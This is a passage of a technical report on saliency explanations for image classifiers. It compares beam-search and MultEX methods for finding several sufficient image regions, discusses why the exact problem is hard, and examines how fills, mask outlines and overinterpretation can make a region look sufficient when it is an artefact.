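Suppression makes each region depend on the ones found before it. In the four-patch example, the removal loop took {b, c} first and so missed {a, b} and {c, d}. The alternative is to collect overlapping regions first and remove the overlap at the end. In the example, a program can collect all three pairs, then drop {b, c} and keep the other two.

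Shitole and colleagues search for many regions first and then separate them, using a coarse grid of patches. Chockler and colleagues do the same at the level of pixels, with a tool called MultEX.

### Beam search on a 7 × 7 grid

Shitole and colleagues cut the image into 49 square patches and look for sets of patches that keep at least 90% of the full image's score. There are about 563 trillion sets, too many to test. They use beam search, which extends several partial solutions side by side and keeps only the best ones at each step:

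1. Compute an ordinary heat map and average it over each patch. Start one partial region from each of the w highest-ranked patches.
2. Extend each partial region in 15 ways, each time adding one of the 15 highest-ranked patches that it doesn't yet contain.
3. Run the classifier on all the extended regions and keep the w regions with the highest scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the regions reach the threshold.

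With a beam width w of 15, each step takes up to 225 classifier runs, so finding regions of ten patches takes about 2,000 runs. Testing every set of ten patches would take 8.2 billion runs.

The four-patch example shows why the width matters. With a width of 2, the search starts from b and c. It then keeps {b, c}, which scores 0.95, and only one of the two pairs that score 0.91. These two regions overlap, so the search again ends with one disjoint region. With a width of 3, it keeps all three pairs.

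The main experiments used a black fill. The program enlarges the 7 × 7 mask smoothly, which rounds the corners of the patches so that the classifier is less likely to mistake them for features. When Shitole and colleagues filled with a blurred copy of the image instead, they found small sufficient regions in more images. They suspect that the edges between visible patches and black areas lower the score.

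On VGG, 80% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images had a sufficient region of at most ten patches, about a fifth of the image. Regions that small were sufficient for only about half of the images when the patches came from a single heat map, made with either Grad-CAM or I-GOS, a method that optimises a mask.

### Two sets of counts that don't agree

Shitole and colleagues counted how many regions per image shared no patch, and how many shared at most one. They summarise the results as about two regions per image without overlap and about five with one shared patch. These are their figures for VGG and a beam width of 15:

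| | Mean number of regions | Most common number | Images with exactly one region |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared patch | 1.87 | 2 | 79% |
| At most one shared patch | 4.51 | 3 | 59% |

The columns are inconsistent. According to the paper's percentages, 79% of images have one disjoint region, 15% have two, 2% have three and 1% have four, so the most common number is one, not two. The reported mean is also too high. These images contribute about 1.2 to the mean, and even if the remaining 3% each had 15 regions, the most a beam of width 15 can return, the mean would be only about 1.6.

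The appendix doesn't resolve the conflict. It repeats the mean of 1.87 next to a mean of 1.73 for ResNet.

Chockler and colleagues later ran the same program on 3,923 ImageNet photographs with VGG19, also at the 90% threshold, and their results support the percentages. The program found exactly one disjoint region in 83% of the photographs, and their counts give a mean of 1.25 regions per image. So for VGG, it is safer to say that this search finds a second disjoint region in a little under a fifth of images.

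Many alternative regions appear to be almost disjoint. Allowing regions to overlap by one patch, which is 2% of the image, lowers the share of images with a single region from 79% to 59%. In about a fifth of images, then, the search found an alternative region that a strict ban on overlap would exclude.

### A graph of what happens when patches disappear

A long list of overlapping regions is hard to read, so Shitole and colleagues choose three, picking them one at a time so that they overlap as little as possible, and build a *structured attention graph* from them. The three regions are at the top with their scores. Below each region are scored copies with one patch deleted, and further deletions follow below those. If deleting a patch causes a large drop in the score, the patch matters in that combination. The graph also shows which smaller parts the regions have in common.

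In one example, VGG wrongly labels a photograph of a seashore "shopping cart". A fence on the shore looks like the side of a cart, and the water reflects the fence. The fence alone gives "shopping cart" a score of 52%, and the fence with its reflection gives more than 83%. The reflection isn't enough by itself, so a search for disjoint sufficient regions would never list it. The graph shows that it adds to the evidence from the fence.

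### What people could predict from the graph

Shitole and colleagues compared the graphs with Grad-CAM and I-GOS heat maps in a study of 60 people, each of whom saw one type of explanation. Each person answered ten questions, each showing a photograph with the classifier's label and two copies of the photograph with different parts blurred. Participants had to say which copy the classifier was more likely to give the original label, first without an explanation and then with one.

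| Explanation shown | Mean score out of 10 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Structured attention graph | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| I-GOS heat map | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| Grad-CAM heat map | 5.3 | 1.0 |

Guessing would give 5 on average, so the heat maps hardly helped. People who saw the graph were also less confident about their wrong answers than about their right ones. With the heat maps, confidence was almost the same for both. The graph took longer to read.

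Another 40 people tested two reduced versions of the display. One group saw the graph without its interactive controls. The other had the controls but saw only the sufficient regions from the top of the graph. Both groups scored significantly lower than people with the full display.

The second reduced version is close to the plain list of masks that a removal loop or an overlap penalty produces. Such a list shows which parts are sufficient, but not what happens when part of a mask is missing. A reader who knows that {a, b}, {b, c} and {c, d} are sufficient can tell that an image showing a and b will do better than one showing a and c, but can't rank two images that each show only part of a region.

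Anyone who presents several masks should report each mask's score alongside its scores with pieces removed. For a mask divided into five pieces, this takes only five more classifier runs.

The test suited the graph because the questions were about partly hidden images, and the graph displays scores for such images. Participants also scored lower without the interactive controls, so some of the advantage came from the interface. The test measured whether participants could predict the classifier's behaviour, not whether they could notice that one of the masks is an artefact.

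### Searchlights on a responsibility map

MultEX starts from a responsibility map rather than a fixed grid. It computes the map with ReX, which repeatedly cuts an image into four parts and tests combinations of them. Chockler and colleagues describe this step in the 2026 journal version of *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*. Each pass usually ends when the parts have shrunk to fewer than ten pixels. If the classifier needs two parts together, ReX keeps one visible while it subdivides the other, then swaps them. By default, the map is the average of 20 passes.

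By default, each pass follows only the smallest combination of parts that keeps the category, so a second region appears on the map mainly because other passes begin with different cuts. For a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of its middle, the map had two peaks after ten passes, one on each side of the person. After 100 passes, the peak at the rear tyre was much stronger, but the other was still visible.

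MultEX then looks for the peaks:

1. It places a disc, the "searchlight", at a random position and hides everything outside it.
2. If the classifier doesn't give the original category, the program enlarges the disc a few times. If that fails too, it returns the disc to its original size and moves it towards higher average responsibility.
3. Once the disc contains a sufficient region, the program trims it. It hides everything again and restores the pixels inside the disc from the highest responsibility to the lowest, until the category returns.
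4. After all the searches, it computes the Dice coefficient for every pair of regions and rejects any collection that contains a pair above the permitted limit. From the remaining collections, it returns the one with the most regions, and in a tie the one with the smallest total area.

MultEX is designed to stop at local peaks, because each may mark a separate region. Most search programs are designed to avoid stopping at a local peak that isn't the highest overall.

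The trimmed regions are sufficient but only approximately minimal. A pixel restored early may turn out to be unnecessary once later pixels are visible.

If the patches in the four-patch example stand in a row, discs at the left, middle and right find {a, b}, {b, c} and {c, d}. The last step allows no overlap, so it returns {a, b} and {c, d}. All four patches have the same responsibility, so the map can't guide the search and the result depends on where the discs land. If each disc is equally likely to find any of the three pairs, ten discs find both outer pairs 97% of the time, and five discs 74% of the time. If a region is so hard to hit that only one disc in twenty finds it, ten discs will miss it 60% of the time.

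Ten is the default in the released software. According to the *Multiple Explanations* page of ReX's documentation, a disc that fails jumps to a random place unless the user asks for movement towards higher responsibility. The MultEX paper instead describes movement towards higher responsibility as the default. In the documentation's example, five searches on a photograph of a peacock found four non-overlapping regions, two of which consist of separate patches.

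The user can also permit some overlap, for example a Dice coefficient of up to 0.5. MultEX applies this limit to each pair of regions, so it doesn't weaken as regions accumulate, unlike Byra and Skibbe's penalty, which compares a new mask with all earlier masks combined. Both methods could still accept a small region inside a much larger one, because the Dice coefficient between them is low.

### Why the exact problem is hard

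An exact method would have to list every minimal sufficient region and then choose the largest disjoint collection. Both steps can be intractable.

The number of minimal regions can grow exponentially with the number of pixels. By definition, no minimal region contains another, so Sperner's theorem limits how many there can be in an image of n pixels. The limit is the number of ways to choose half of the pixels (rounded down), and it roughly doubles with each additional pixel. For four patches the limit is six, and the toy classifier has three minimal regions. The classifier that looks for green pixels, described at the start of this report, reaches the limit.

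Even checking one region is hard. A single classifier run shows whether the region is sufficient, but proving that it is minimal means ruling out every smaller part, and a region of 20 patches has about a million of them. Chockler and colleagues (2026) prove that this problem is co-NP-complete. For co-NP-complete problems, a "no" can have a short proof, here one smaller part that is also sufficient, but nobody knows a fast general way to confirm a "yes".

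The MultEX paper places the problem in the class DP, which contains co-NP. That result comes from a general theory of causes in which variables can influence one another. The 2026 proof uses the fact that pixels don't influence one another, since covering a cat's ear leaves the pixels of its eye unchanged. The problem is also much easier for monotonic classifiers, where it is enough to hide the region's pixels one at a time.

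The MultEX paper also proves that finding a second region is, in general, no easier than finding the first.

If we had a complete list of regions, we could draw a point for each one and a line between any two that overlap too much. We would then need to find the largest set of points with no lines between them. This is the *independent set* problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. For the toy classifier, the drawing is the chain {a, b} – {b, c} – {c, d}, and the best choice is the two end regions, {a, b} and {c, d}.

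The difficulty doesn't matter much for a short list. Ten regions have 1,024 possible collections, which a computer can check almost instantly, so MultEX can find the largest permitted collection among the regions it has. Thirty regions would have more than a billion. In practice, the bigger risk is that the search missed some regions.

### MultEX and the graph method on the same images

Chockler and colleagues ran both programs on 3,923 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, allowing no overlap. Each region had to reach 90% of the original confidence. MultEX's regions also had to keep the original category as the top prediction, which the graph method doesn't require.

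| Disjoint regions found | Images, MultEX | Images, graph method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,052 | 2,757 |
| 2 | 1,216 | 733 |
| 3 | 489 | 246 |
| 4 | 135 | 103 |
| 5 | 30 | 42 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 42 |

MultEX found more than one region in 1,871 images (48%), and the graph method did so in 1,166 (30%). However, the graph method found five or more regions in 84 images, compared with 31 for MultEX. MultEX also found more than one region more often than the graph method in two other sets of photographs. The rates were 36% and 21% on PASCAL VOC, and 45% and 27% on ECSSD, a set of complex scenes.

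The paper says that the results for other networks follow the same pattern, but its appendix contradicts this. With the same ImageNet photographs and the same threshold, the order reverses:

| Network | Images with more than one region, MultEX | Images with more than one region, graph method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1,871 | 1,166 |
| ConvNeXt-Large (convolutional) | 498 | 1,094 |
| ViT-B/32 (vision transformer) | 213 | 406 |

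Chockler and colleagues' own figures don't support their claim that the two programs perform very similarly on the transformer when regions whose category isn't ranked first are excluded. They list only 122 photographs with such a region, so excluding all 122 would still leave the graph method with at least 284 images, compared with 213 for MultEX.

The reversal may occur because a disc suits evidence concentrated in one place, while the grid search can combine patches from anywhere in the image. Chockler and colleagues observe that ConvNeXt needs few pixels to choose a category but many to reach high confidence. They also acknowledge that MultEX can have difficulty with regions made of separate pieces. In a preliminary test on the photograph of the bus behind a person, though, MultEX found a region with pieces on both sides of the person, while the graph method included the person's shoulder.

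MultEX's regions covered about 8% of the image on average, compared with 14% (roughly seven patches) for the graph method. Smaller regions leave more room for others. But the 8% seems to come from MultEX's default setting, which only requires the category to remain the top prediction, while the 14% is for the 90% threshold. Chockler and colleagues say MultEX's regions become a little larger when the threshold rises.

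The graph method needs the network's gradients for its heat map, while MultEX needs only the classifier's output and so also works on a proprietary classifier.

### Low thresholds and the tennis player's shorts

Chockler and colleagues object that the graph method counts any region that keeps a given fraction of the original score as an explanation, even if another category scores higher. For example, if the full image scores 0.30 for "racket", a region that scores 0.28 for "racket" and 0.35 for "sock" passes the 90% test, although the classifier would classify the region as "sock".

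At the 90% threshold, ResNet-50 still ranked the original category first in 94% of the ImageNet images. When Chockler and colleagues lowered the threshold to 1%, the original category ranked first in only 2%, and for one region it ranked 831st out of 1,000. At that threshold, the program reported eight or more regions for 684 images. Chockler and colleagues rightly call these results uninformative, but Shitole and colleagues never proposed a threshold that low.

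A related complaint, directed at Jiang and colleagues (2024), is that the graph method can produce thousands of explanations for one image. Their paper, *Comparing the Decision Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation*, deletes patches from minimal regions and counts the combinations that keep a high share of the score. *I Am Big, You Are Little* (2025) repeats the objection that the underlying definition is highly unusual. A large count doesn't by itself discredit a definition, because the number of minimal regions can also be exponential under MultEX's own definition when regions are allowed to overlap.

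MultEX's default has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't account for how far the score has fallen. The "racket" photograph shows both the value and the risk of this. The tennis player's shorts scored slightly higher than either region on the racket. A user who saw only one of the racket regions would have no reason to doubt the classifier, while a user who saw only the shorts might conclude that the classifier doesn't use the racket. A user who saw all three regions would know that the racket is enough for the prediction and that the shorts' high score is odd and should be investigated.

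A stricter threshold might have hidden the problem. The shorts scored 0.25, so under the 90% condition they would count only if the full photograph scored no more than about 0.28. A low threshold is therefore useful for finding suspicious regions, provided that the user sees each region's score. For counting the classifier's strong alternatives, it makes more sense to require both the top category and 90% of the confidence.

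### Sets of labelled objects

Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, use objects that people have outlined and named, such as "bed" and "wall", instead of patches. Their beam search starts with everything blurred and adds one object at a time. Once a set of objects keeps 95% of the original score, the program stores the set and stops extending it. Of the other sets, the three best go on to the next round. The program also softens the edges of the visible objects, since a sharp outline could reveal what the object is.

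A final step deletes every stored set that contains another stored set. For example, if the program stored both {wall, sofa, lamp} and {wall, sofa}, it would delete the first. But if it had dropped "wall" and "sofa" early because each scored poorly alone, it might never have tested {wall, sofa}, and the set with the unnecessary lamp would remain. Vasu and colleagues prove that the search finds every minimal set if the beam is wide enough and adding an object never lowers the score. The ladybug photograph shows that adding an object can lower a real classifier's score.

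The sets can overlap. Most contain about three objects, and one object can appear in several of them.

Named objects make it possible to combine results from many images, which is difficult with pixel masks. To summarise a category, the program picks the set that explains the most images, then the set that explains the most of those left over, and so on. For "bedroom" in ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes, the most common sets were:

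| Sufficient set | Share of bedroom images |
|---|---|
| bed | 26% |
| wall and bed | 25% |
| wall and background | 7% |
| wall and sofa | 5% |
| wall | 4% |
| wall, floor and bed | 3% |

In some images the bed is enough for the classifier to predict "bedroom", while in others it also needs the wall. Images explained by "wall" alone are worth checking, because most other rooms have walls too. For bedrooms and streets, about 20 sets of objects like these explained roughly 85% of new images.

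Vasu and colleagues also measured how much of the score remained after they removed every object that appeared in any of the sets. On ADE20K, an average of 11% of the original score remained for VGG-19 and 31% for the transformer ViT-B. They conclude that the sets only partly capture the transformer's decisions. The remaining score varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points for the transformer, so some images may still have contained enough evidence for the decision.

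The method can only find evidence that matches the labels. If a classifier recognises a bed by the pattern on a pillow, the program will report the whole bed unless someone has outlined the pillow separately. Vasu and colleagues suggest outlining objects automatically with a segmentation model such as Segment Anything. This would save labour, but the possible pieces would still be set before the search starts.

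### How this compares with suppression

Searching first makes the result depend less on the order in which regions are found. A poor first region doesn't block better ones, because the program chooses among the regions only after collecting them all. The user can also change the permitted overlap without running the classifier again, whereas a penalty or a removal loop would require a new search from the second region on.

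The advantage depends on collecting a varied set of regions, which neither beam search nor searchlights guarantee. Beam search keeps the highest-scoring regions, so slight variations of one strong region can fill all 15 places and push out a weaker region elsewhere in the image. Searchlight discs move towards higher responsibility, so they can keep ending at the same peak. Suppression addresses this directly by forcing the search away from what it has already found.

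Removal also has a natural stopping point, whereas the graph method and MultEX stop when they have used up their beam or searchlights, even if the rest of the image contains another region. One could combine the two approaches by collecting regions, hiding the largest disjoint set of them and running the classifier once more. If the score is still above the threshold, the program should search again in what remains.

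With the four-patch classifier, the combined method would first choose {a, b} and {c, d}, leaving no patches to search. If the first stage had found only {b, c}, the check would cover only a and d, whose score of 0.3 is too low, and the program would stop with one region. The check can therefore find a missed region that doesn't overlap the chosen ones, but not a better way to divide the same pixels.

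The running time per image is similar to that of removing pixels in groups. Chockler and colleagues report 15 seconds for MultEX and 10 seconds for the graph method at the 90% threshold, on a machine with Nvidia A40 graphics cards. Shitole and colleagues' search with a beam width of 15 took 28 seconds on an older card. Kawano and colleagues' removal program took between half a second and 42 seconds, depending on the number of groups. Byra and Skibbe's coordinate network takes about three minutes for each mask. These times come from different networks and hardware, so only the large differences are informative.

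A removal loop or an overlap penalty needs another full search for each additional region. MultEX computes its responsibility map once, and Chockler and colleagues say that searching it for further regions takes little extra computation. The simplest way to find regions that the default setting misses is therefore to raise the number of searchlights well above ten, which adds little computation to the search. The final selection would then need a faster method than checking every collection of regions.

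## Why a sufficient region can still be an artefact

A later mask that passes the preservation test may show another part of the object, such as an aeroplane's tail after an earlier mask has covered the nose. It may instead show context that the classifier uses, as it might use water to predict "boat". Or it may be an artefact, a region that passes because of the fill, the mask's outline or the search rather than the image content it keeps.

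Looking at a region often doesn't reveal whether it is an artefact, because a classifier can use real evidence that makes no sense to a person. If most training photographs of one category came from a camera that darkens the corners, a dark corner would be real evidence for that category, even in new photographs from the same source. Conversely, a mask on a car's wheel looks reasonable, but the classifier may be responding to the round edge between the visible patch and the fill.

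### Photographs full of holes

When a region covers 5% of a photograph, the fill covers the other 95%. The classifier learned from whole photographs, so its training doesn't determine how it should respond to such an image. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of 16 × 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and recorded ResNet-50's predictions. As they blacked out more patches, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated categories, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the image was black, most predictions had little to do with the original one. The label also changed quickly when they hid the least relevant patches first, so lost content can't be the main cause of these changes.

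The pattern of the holes can matter more than what they hide. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) measured ResNet-50's accuracy on images with different amounts blacked out. Averaged over all amounts, accuracy was 34% when they hid the most important patches first, but only 18% when they hid patches at random. Important patches tend to lie together, so hiding them leaves one large hole, whereas hiding random patches leaves scattered black squares that look like a crossword.

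This bias usually works against the original label, so real evidence fails the preservation test. But it also favours some labels, and a region can then pass without containing evidence for them. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), Sridhar, Xue and Wong describe a vision transformer that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. When they black out irrelevant parts of the scan, the prediction changes to "healthy" although the tumour is still visible, and this shift is systematic. A mask search on a scan that the model labels "healthy" could therefore find many sufficient regions that need not contain any sign of health.

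### A fill that suggests a class

A classifier can treat the colour of the fill as evidence. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that when they covered part of an image in black, ResNet-50 often mistook the prairie grouse, a brown bird, for a black grouse. It also mistook the bee-eater, a colourful bird, for a kite or a vulture.

The 2019 removal loop checks the score of the fill alone, so it misses high scores that come from combining the fill with the retained region. For example, a plain black image and a beak on a neutral background may each get a low score for "black grouse", while a beak surrounded by black gets a high one.

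### An outline that gives the object away

If someone covers a pair of sunglasses precisely, the covered area still has the shape of sunglasses. Balasubramanian and Feizi measured how much this shape helps a classifier. They covered the object and recorded the accuracy, then cut the same mask into four pieces, moved each to the opposite corner and recorded the accuracy again. The broken mask uncovers much of the object, so accuracy should rise sharply. For sunglasses and obelisks, it rose much less with a black or grey fill than with *layer masking*, their own method, which makes the network skip the hidden pixels. The outline of the intact mask had apparently helped the classifier recognise the object. The fill colour may have helped too, because sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey.

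The tests used masks that hide an object, but a mask that keeps the object has the same outline. A region cut exactly along the edge of an obelisk gives the classifier the obelisk's silhouette, regardless of what the stone inside looks like. Smooth masks blur small details of an outline but can still follow a simple shape.

### The best of very many masks

A mask search looks for the highest score among an enormous number of possible masks, rather than testing one region chosen in advance. On a 28 × 28 grid, there are about 10^66 ways to keep 39 cells, or 5% of the image. If only one in a billion of these masks passed by accident, that would still be about 10^57 masks. Smoothness rules help partly because they exclude most of them. But a gradient search can find the rest without relying on chance, because each step changes the mask in whatever way raises the score.

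Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, warn of an adversarial weakness: a network trained to draw masks can learn to exploit one fixed classifier without marking anything sensible. Training the network against a changing pool of classifiers generally gave masks that located objects better. But the researchers point out that these masks show what any of many classifiers could use, and so may not explain the particular classifier being studied.

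Selection can also exaggerate real evidence. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) proves that an explanation chosen to support the predicted class can make that class look more likely than it is on the full input, because the selection leaves out evidence against the class. In one of the paper's examples, a patient's predicted chance of readmission, based on a hospital note, is 55%. Hiding the word "denies" in "denies chest pain" could raise it to 80%. Similarly, a mask for "dog" in a photograph of a dog and a cat will hide the cat. The dog is real evidence, but its score without the cat overstates how strongly the whole photograph supports "dog".

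### Why later rounds are more exposed

Suppose an image has three regions of real evidence, which score 0.95, 0.7 and 0.2 on their own, and its best accidental mask scores 0.5. An unrestricted search finds the region that scores 0.95. Suppression then rules that region out, so the second round finds the one that scores 0.7. In the third round, the best remaining real region scores only 0.2, so the search returns the accidental mask instead. Suppression has ruled out the strong evidence but left most of the accidental masks available, because there are so many of them.

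A strict threshold would reject the mask that scores 0.5, but the more lenient top-category rule might accept it, along with many weaker masks. This is why the region on the tennis player's shorts needs checking.

Suppression also affects the shape of later masks. If the first mask follows the outline of a bird and the next has to stay outside it, part of the next mask's edge may trace the same outline. The classifier could then recognise the silhouette although the bird itself is hidden. A removal loop has a further problem, because every search after the first starts from an image that already has holes. All this follows from how the searches work, but measuring the size of the effect would require counting the artefacts in each round.

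### Confident predictions from 5% of the pixels

The 2020 follow-up by Carter and colleagues is the most detailed study of sufficient regions that mean nothing to people. They say a classifier *overinterprets* an image when it finds strong evidence for a class in parts where a person would see nothing relevant.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten categories and three convolutional networks: ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16. At a confidence threshold of 99%, the average sufficient subset covered 2.2% to 2.5% of the image, or about 25 pixels. The ImageNet experiments used Inception v3 and ResNet-50, with the faster batched search. At a threshold of 90%, the average sufficient subset for Inception v3 covered 9% of the image, and many of its pixels lay along the borders. The pixels traced the edge of the plate and the table in a photograph of a pizza, and were in the sky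 in one of a traffic light.

Carter and colleagues then asked whether such pixels carry information that a network could learn from. In every training and test image, they kept only the pixels that backward selection had removed last, 5% for CIFAR-10 and 10% for ImageNet, and set the others to the average value. They ran the original networks on these images, and also trained new networks on them from scratch. For comparison, they repeated both steps with randomly chosen pixels. These are the percentages of test images classified correctly:

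| Network | Full images | Selected pixels, original network | Random pixels, original network | Selected pixels, retrained | Random pixels, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 (CIFAR-10) | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 (CIFAR-10) | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 (CIFAR-10) | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |
| Inception v3 (ImageNet) | 77.2 | 73.9 | 0.8 | 71.4 | 64.5 |
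| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 76.1 | 45.1 | 0.3 | 65.7 | 55.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the original networks did almost as well with 5% of the pixels as with all of them, and their confidence was on average 1 to 4 percentage points higher with the 5%.

People did far worse. Four volunteers sorted 100 CIFAR-10 images into the ten categories, first with 5% of the pixels visible, then with 30% and then with 50%. Their average accuracy was 19%, 40% and 68%, compared with an earlier estimate of about 94% for full images and 10% for guessing. The test was small, and the volunteers had no practice. The original networks had no practice with sparse images either, and they scored no better than guessing on random pixels, but training on such pixels raised their accuracy to about 50%. The human result therefore shows that the selected pixels mean little to an untrained viewer, but they may still contain something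 of the object.

### A signal in the dataset or a product of masking?

Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels are valid statistical patterns in the datasets. If so, CIFAR-10 photographs of ships and frogs really do differ in a few scattered pixels, and a network that relies on them has learned something true but useless outside the benchmark. Carter and colleagues distinguish this from adversarial examples, in which someone alters the pixels, because every visible pixel here keeps its original value.

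The main supporting evidence comes from retraining. A new network, even one with a different design, can learn from the selected pixels and generalize to test images. On CIFAR-10, random pixels are much less useful.

Alternatively, the choice of pixels may itself reveal the class, as the erased patches can in adversarial erasing. Backward selection could cause this because it keeps the pixels that best support the class the original network predicted from the full image. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) defines a selection method as leaking the label if knowing that the method chose certain features changes the probability of the label, compared with knowing only those features' values.

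Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, show that a mask can reveal an image's class without any of its pixel values. They made masks for CIFAR-10 with several heat-map methods and trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. When the missing pixels were filled with a constant value, a simple network could identify them almost perfectly, so a retrained classifier can infer the mask from the filled image. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes the same flaw in tests that retrain on images with a fixed fill.

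Rong and colleagues didn't use backward selection, so their result shows only that such leakage is possible in the overinterpretation study. Accuracies reported in that study's appendix make it likely. When trained on full images, a ResNet20 reaches 92.5% and a ResNet18 reaches 95.2%. When Carter and colleagues trained a ResNet20 on the pixels that a ResNet18 had selected, it reached 94.9%. A ResNet18 trained on pixels that a ResNet20 had selected reached only 92.5%. In both cases, the new network's accuracy was close to that of the network that had selected the pixels. It is hard to see why a ResNet20 should do better with 5% of each photograph than with all of it, unless the choice of pixels reveals the ResNet18's prediction.

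The ImageNet results suggest the same thing, though less clearly. Random pixels can't reveal the class by their positions, yet an Inception v3 trained on a random 10% of pixels reached 64.5% accuracy, not far below the 71.4% for selected pixels. Most of the accuracy therefore doesn't depend on which pixels are kept, because a scattered tenth of a photograph still shows a coarse version of the whole. When the right category only has to be among the network's top five, random pixels do better, with 85.4% against 83.7%. That would make sense if selected pixels mainly reveal another network's first choice.

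In another test, where the networks had trained only on full images, one ResNet18 classified the pixels selected for it with 94.8% accuracy. On the same pixels, a second ResNet18 that differed only in its training run scored 25.8%, a VGG16 27.5% and a ResNet20 29.2%. If the pixels carried a strong signal that any good classifier learns, the second ResNet18 should have done much better. Carter and colleagues respond that the dataset contains many different signals and that each network learns its own. That is possible, but a search that exploits the quirks of one network would produce the same figures. The other networks still did better than the 10% they would get on random pixels, so they have part of the signal in common.

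The study shows that these networks can make highly confident predictions from a few pixels that mean nothing to people, but not that they rely on those pixels when given the whole photograph. The retraining results also can't distinguish patterns in the dataset from patterns that the selection created. Training a network on the backward-selection masks alone would help to distinguish them.

Two other findings are useful in practice whichever reading is right. Averaging the outputs of several networks made the sufficient subsets larger, presumably because a subset then has to work for several networks with different quirks. Misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about the misclassified images, so a very small subset may be a sign that the prediction is wrong.

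### The same region with a different fill

The classifier always sees a region together with the fill that replaces the rest of the image, so sufficiency is a property of the region and fill combined. Jain and colleagues explained ResNet-50's predictions using LIME, a method that scores image regions by switching them on and off, with eight fill colours. The top-ranked regions for one colour matched those for another barely more than randomly chosen regions would.

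One remedy is to fill the hidden area with something that could plausibly be there. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, let a generative model paint the hidden part to match the visible part. In principle, the score of a region is then an average over many plausible completions:

score(region) = average of f(visible content + sampled completion)

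They compared six fills on the same classifier: the average colour, blur, random colours, the average of nearby pixels, and two generative models. The marked regions changed with the fill. Those for average colour, blur and random colours included more scattered specks and lines away from the object. The stronger generative model produced the smallest share of marked area outside the box around the object. Like precision, this share is only a rough guide to what the classifier uses.

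Later results for generative fills are less favourable. Phang and colleagues tried two of them while training masks for a fixed classifier, and measured how often the masks failed to locate the object. The error was about 39.5% with either one, compared with 36.2% for blur and 36.1% when the hidden pixels were set to zero.

A generative fill can also create another artefact. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that if a dog's snout is hidden, the model may paint a snout back. In a preservation test, this could make almost any recognisable fragment sufficient. Given only an ear, a good generative model might paint the rest of the dog, and the classifier would then recognise the painted dog. A better generative model produces a more natural image, but it also makes the score a weaker measure of the ear's own contribution.

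Rong and colleagues avoid inventing objects by filling each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Each of the four direct neighbours has a weight of 1/6, and each diagonal one has a weight of 1/12. This fill makes the mask much harder to detect. It also made their comparisons of heat-map methods more consistent. They ranked the methods by removing the most important pixels first, then again by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a constant fill and 0.61 with the new fill. Researchers still use this fill to check for leakage, for example in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026).

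### Leaving the hidden part out altogether

A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches, so a program can drop the hidden patches instead of filling them in. When Jain and colleagues did this with a small transformer, ViT-S, its predictions didn't concentrate in a few categories, and those that changed stayed close in meaning to the originals. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) goes further and states that dropping patches causes no missingness bias. For convolutional networks, Balasubramanian and Feizi's layer masking has a similar effect. With half of the patches missing, ResNet-50 still classified more than 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

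Dropping patches removes the colour of the fill, but artefacts can still arise in other ways. Each remaining patch carries a code for its position, so the transformer still has information about which parts are missing. Its training also included few or no such incomplete sets, and the search still picks the best of very many masks. Carter and colleagues also searched one vision transformer, and showed an example in which it made a prediction with over 90% confidence from pixels that made no sense to them.

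Sridhar and colleagues correct the output instead. They replace the classifier's pre-softmax scores z with Wz + b, choosing W and b so that the corrected prediction for a partly hidden image matches the original prediction for the full one. On medical data, this often reduced the bias more than adapting the transformer to ignore hidden patches, while using other fills gave inconsistent results. However, W and b are fitted to restore the original prediction even from training images in which the masking has hidden the tumour, so in a mask search the correction could make a region look sufficient when the evidence is gone.

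### Surviving random values with high probability

A stricter approach is to require that the decision survive many different fills. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, define this for classifiers with yes-or-no inputs. Keep the features in a set S at their original values and give all the others random values. S is sufficient at level δ if the decision stays the same with a probability of at least δ:

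P(f(y) = f(x), given that y equals x on S) ≥ δ

With δ = 1, this is the strict sufficiency of formal work, whereas the ordinary preservation test tries just one filling.

A small rule from their paper shows the difference. The answer is "yes" if A and B both hold, or if C doesn't hold. In the input to explain, all three hold, so the answer is "yes" because of A and B. Giving the other features random values keeps the answer at "yes" with these probabilities:

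| Features kept | A and B | A | none | A and C | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | 1 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

At δ = 0.9, neither keeping A alone nor keeping A and C is enough. Suppose the fill sets every hidden feature to "doesn't hold", much as black pixels do. Keeping A alone then passes the preservation test, because the fill has switched C off. Keeping nothing passes too. Filling with random values instead reveals that A is an artefact of the fill.

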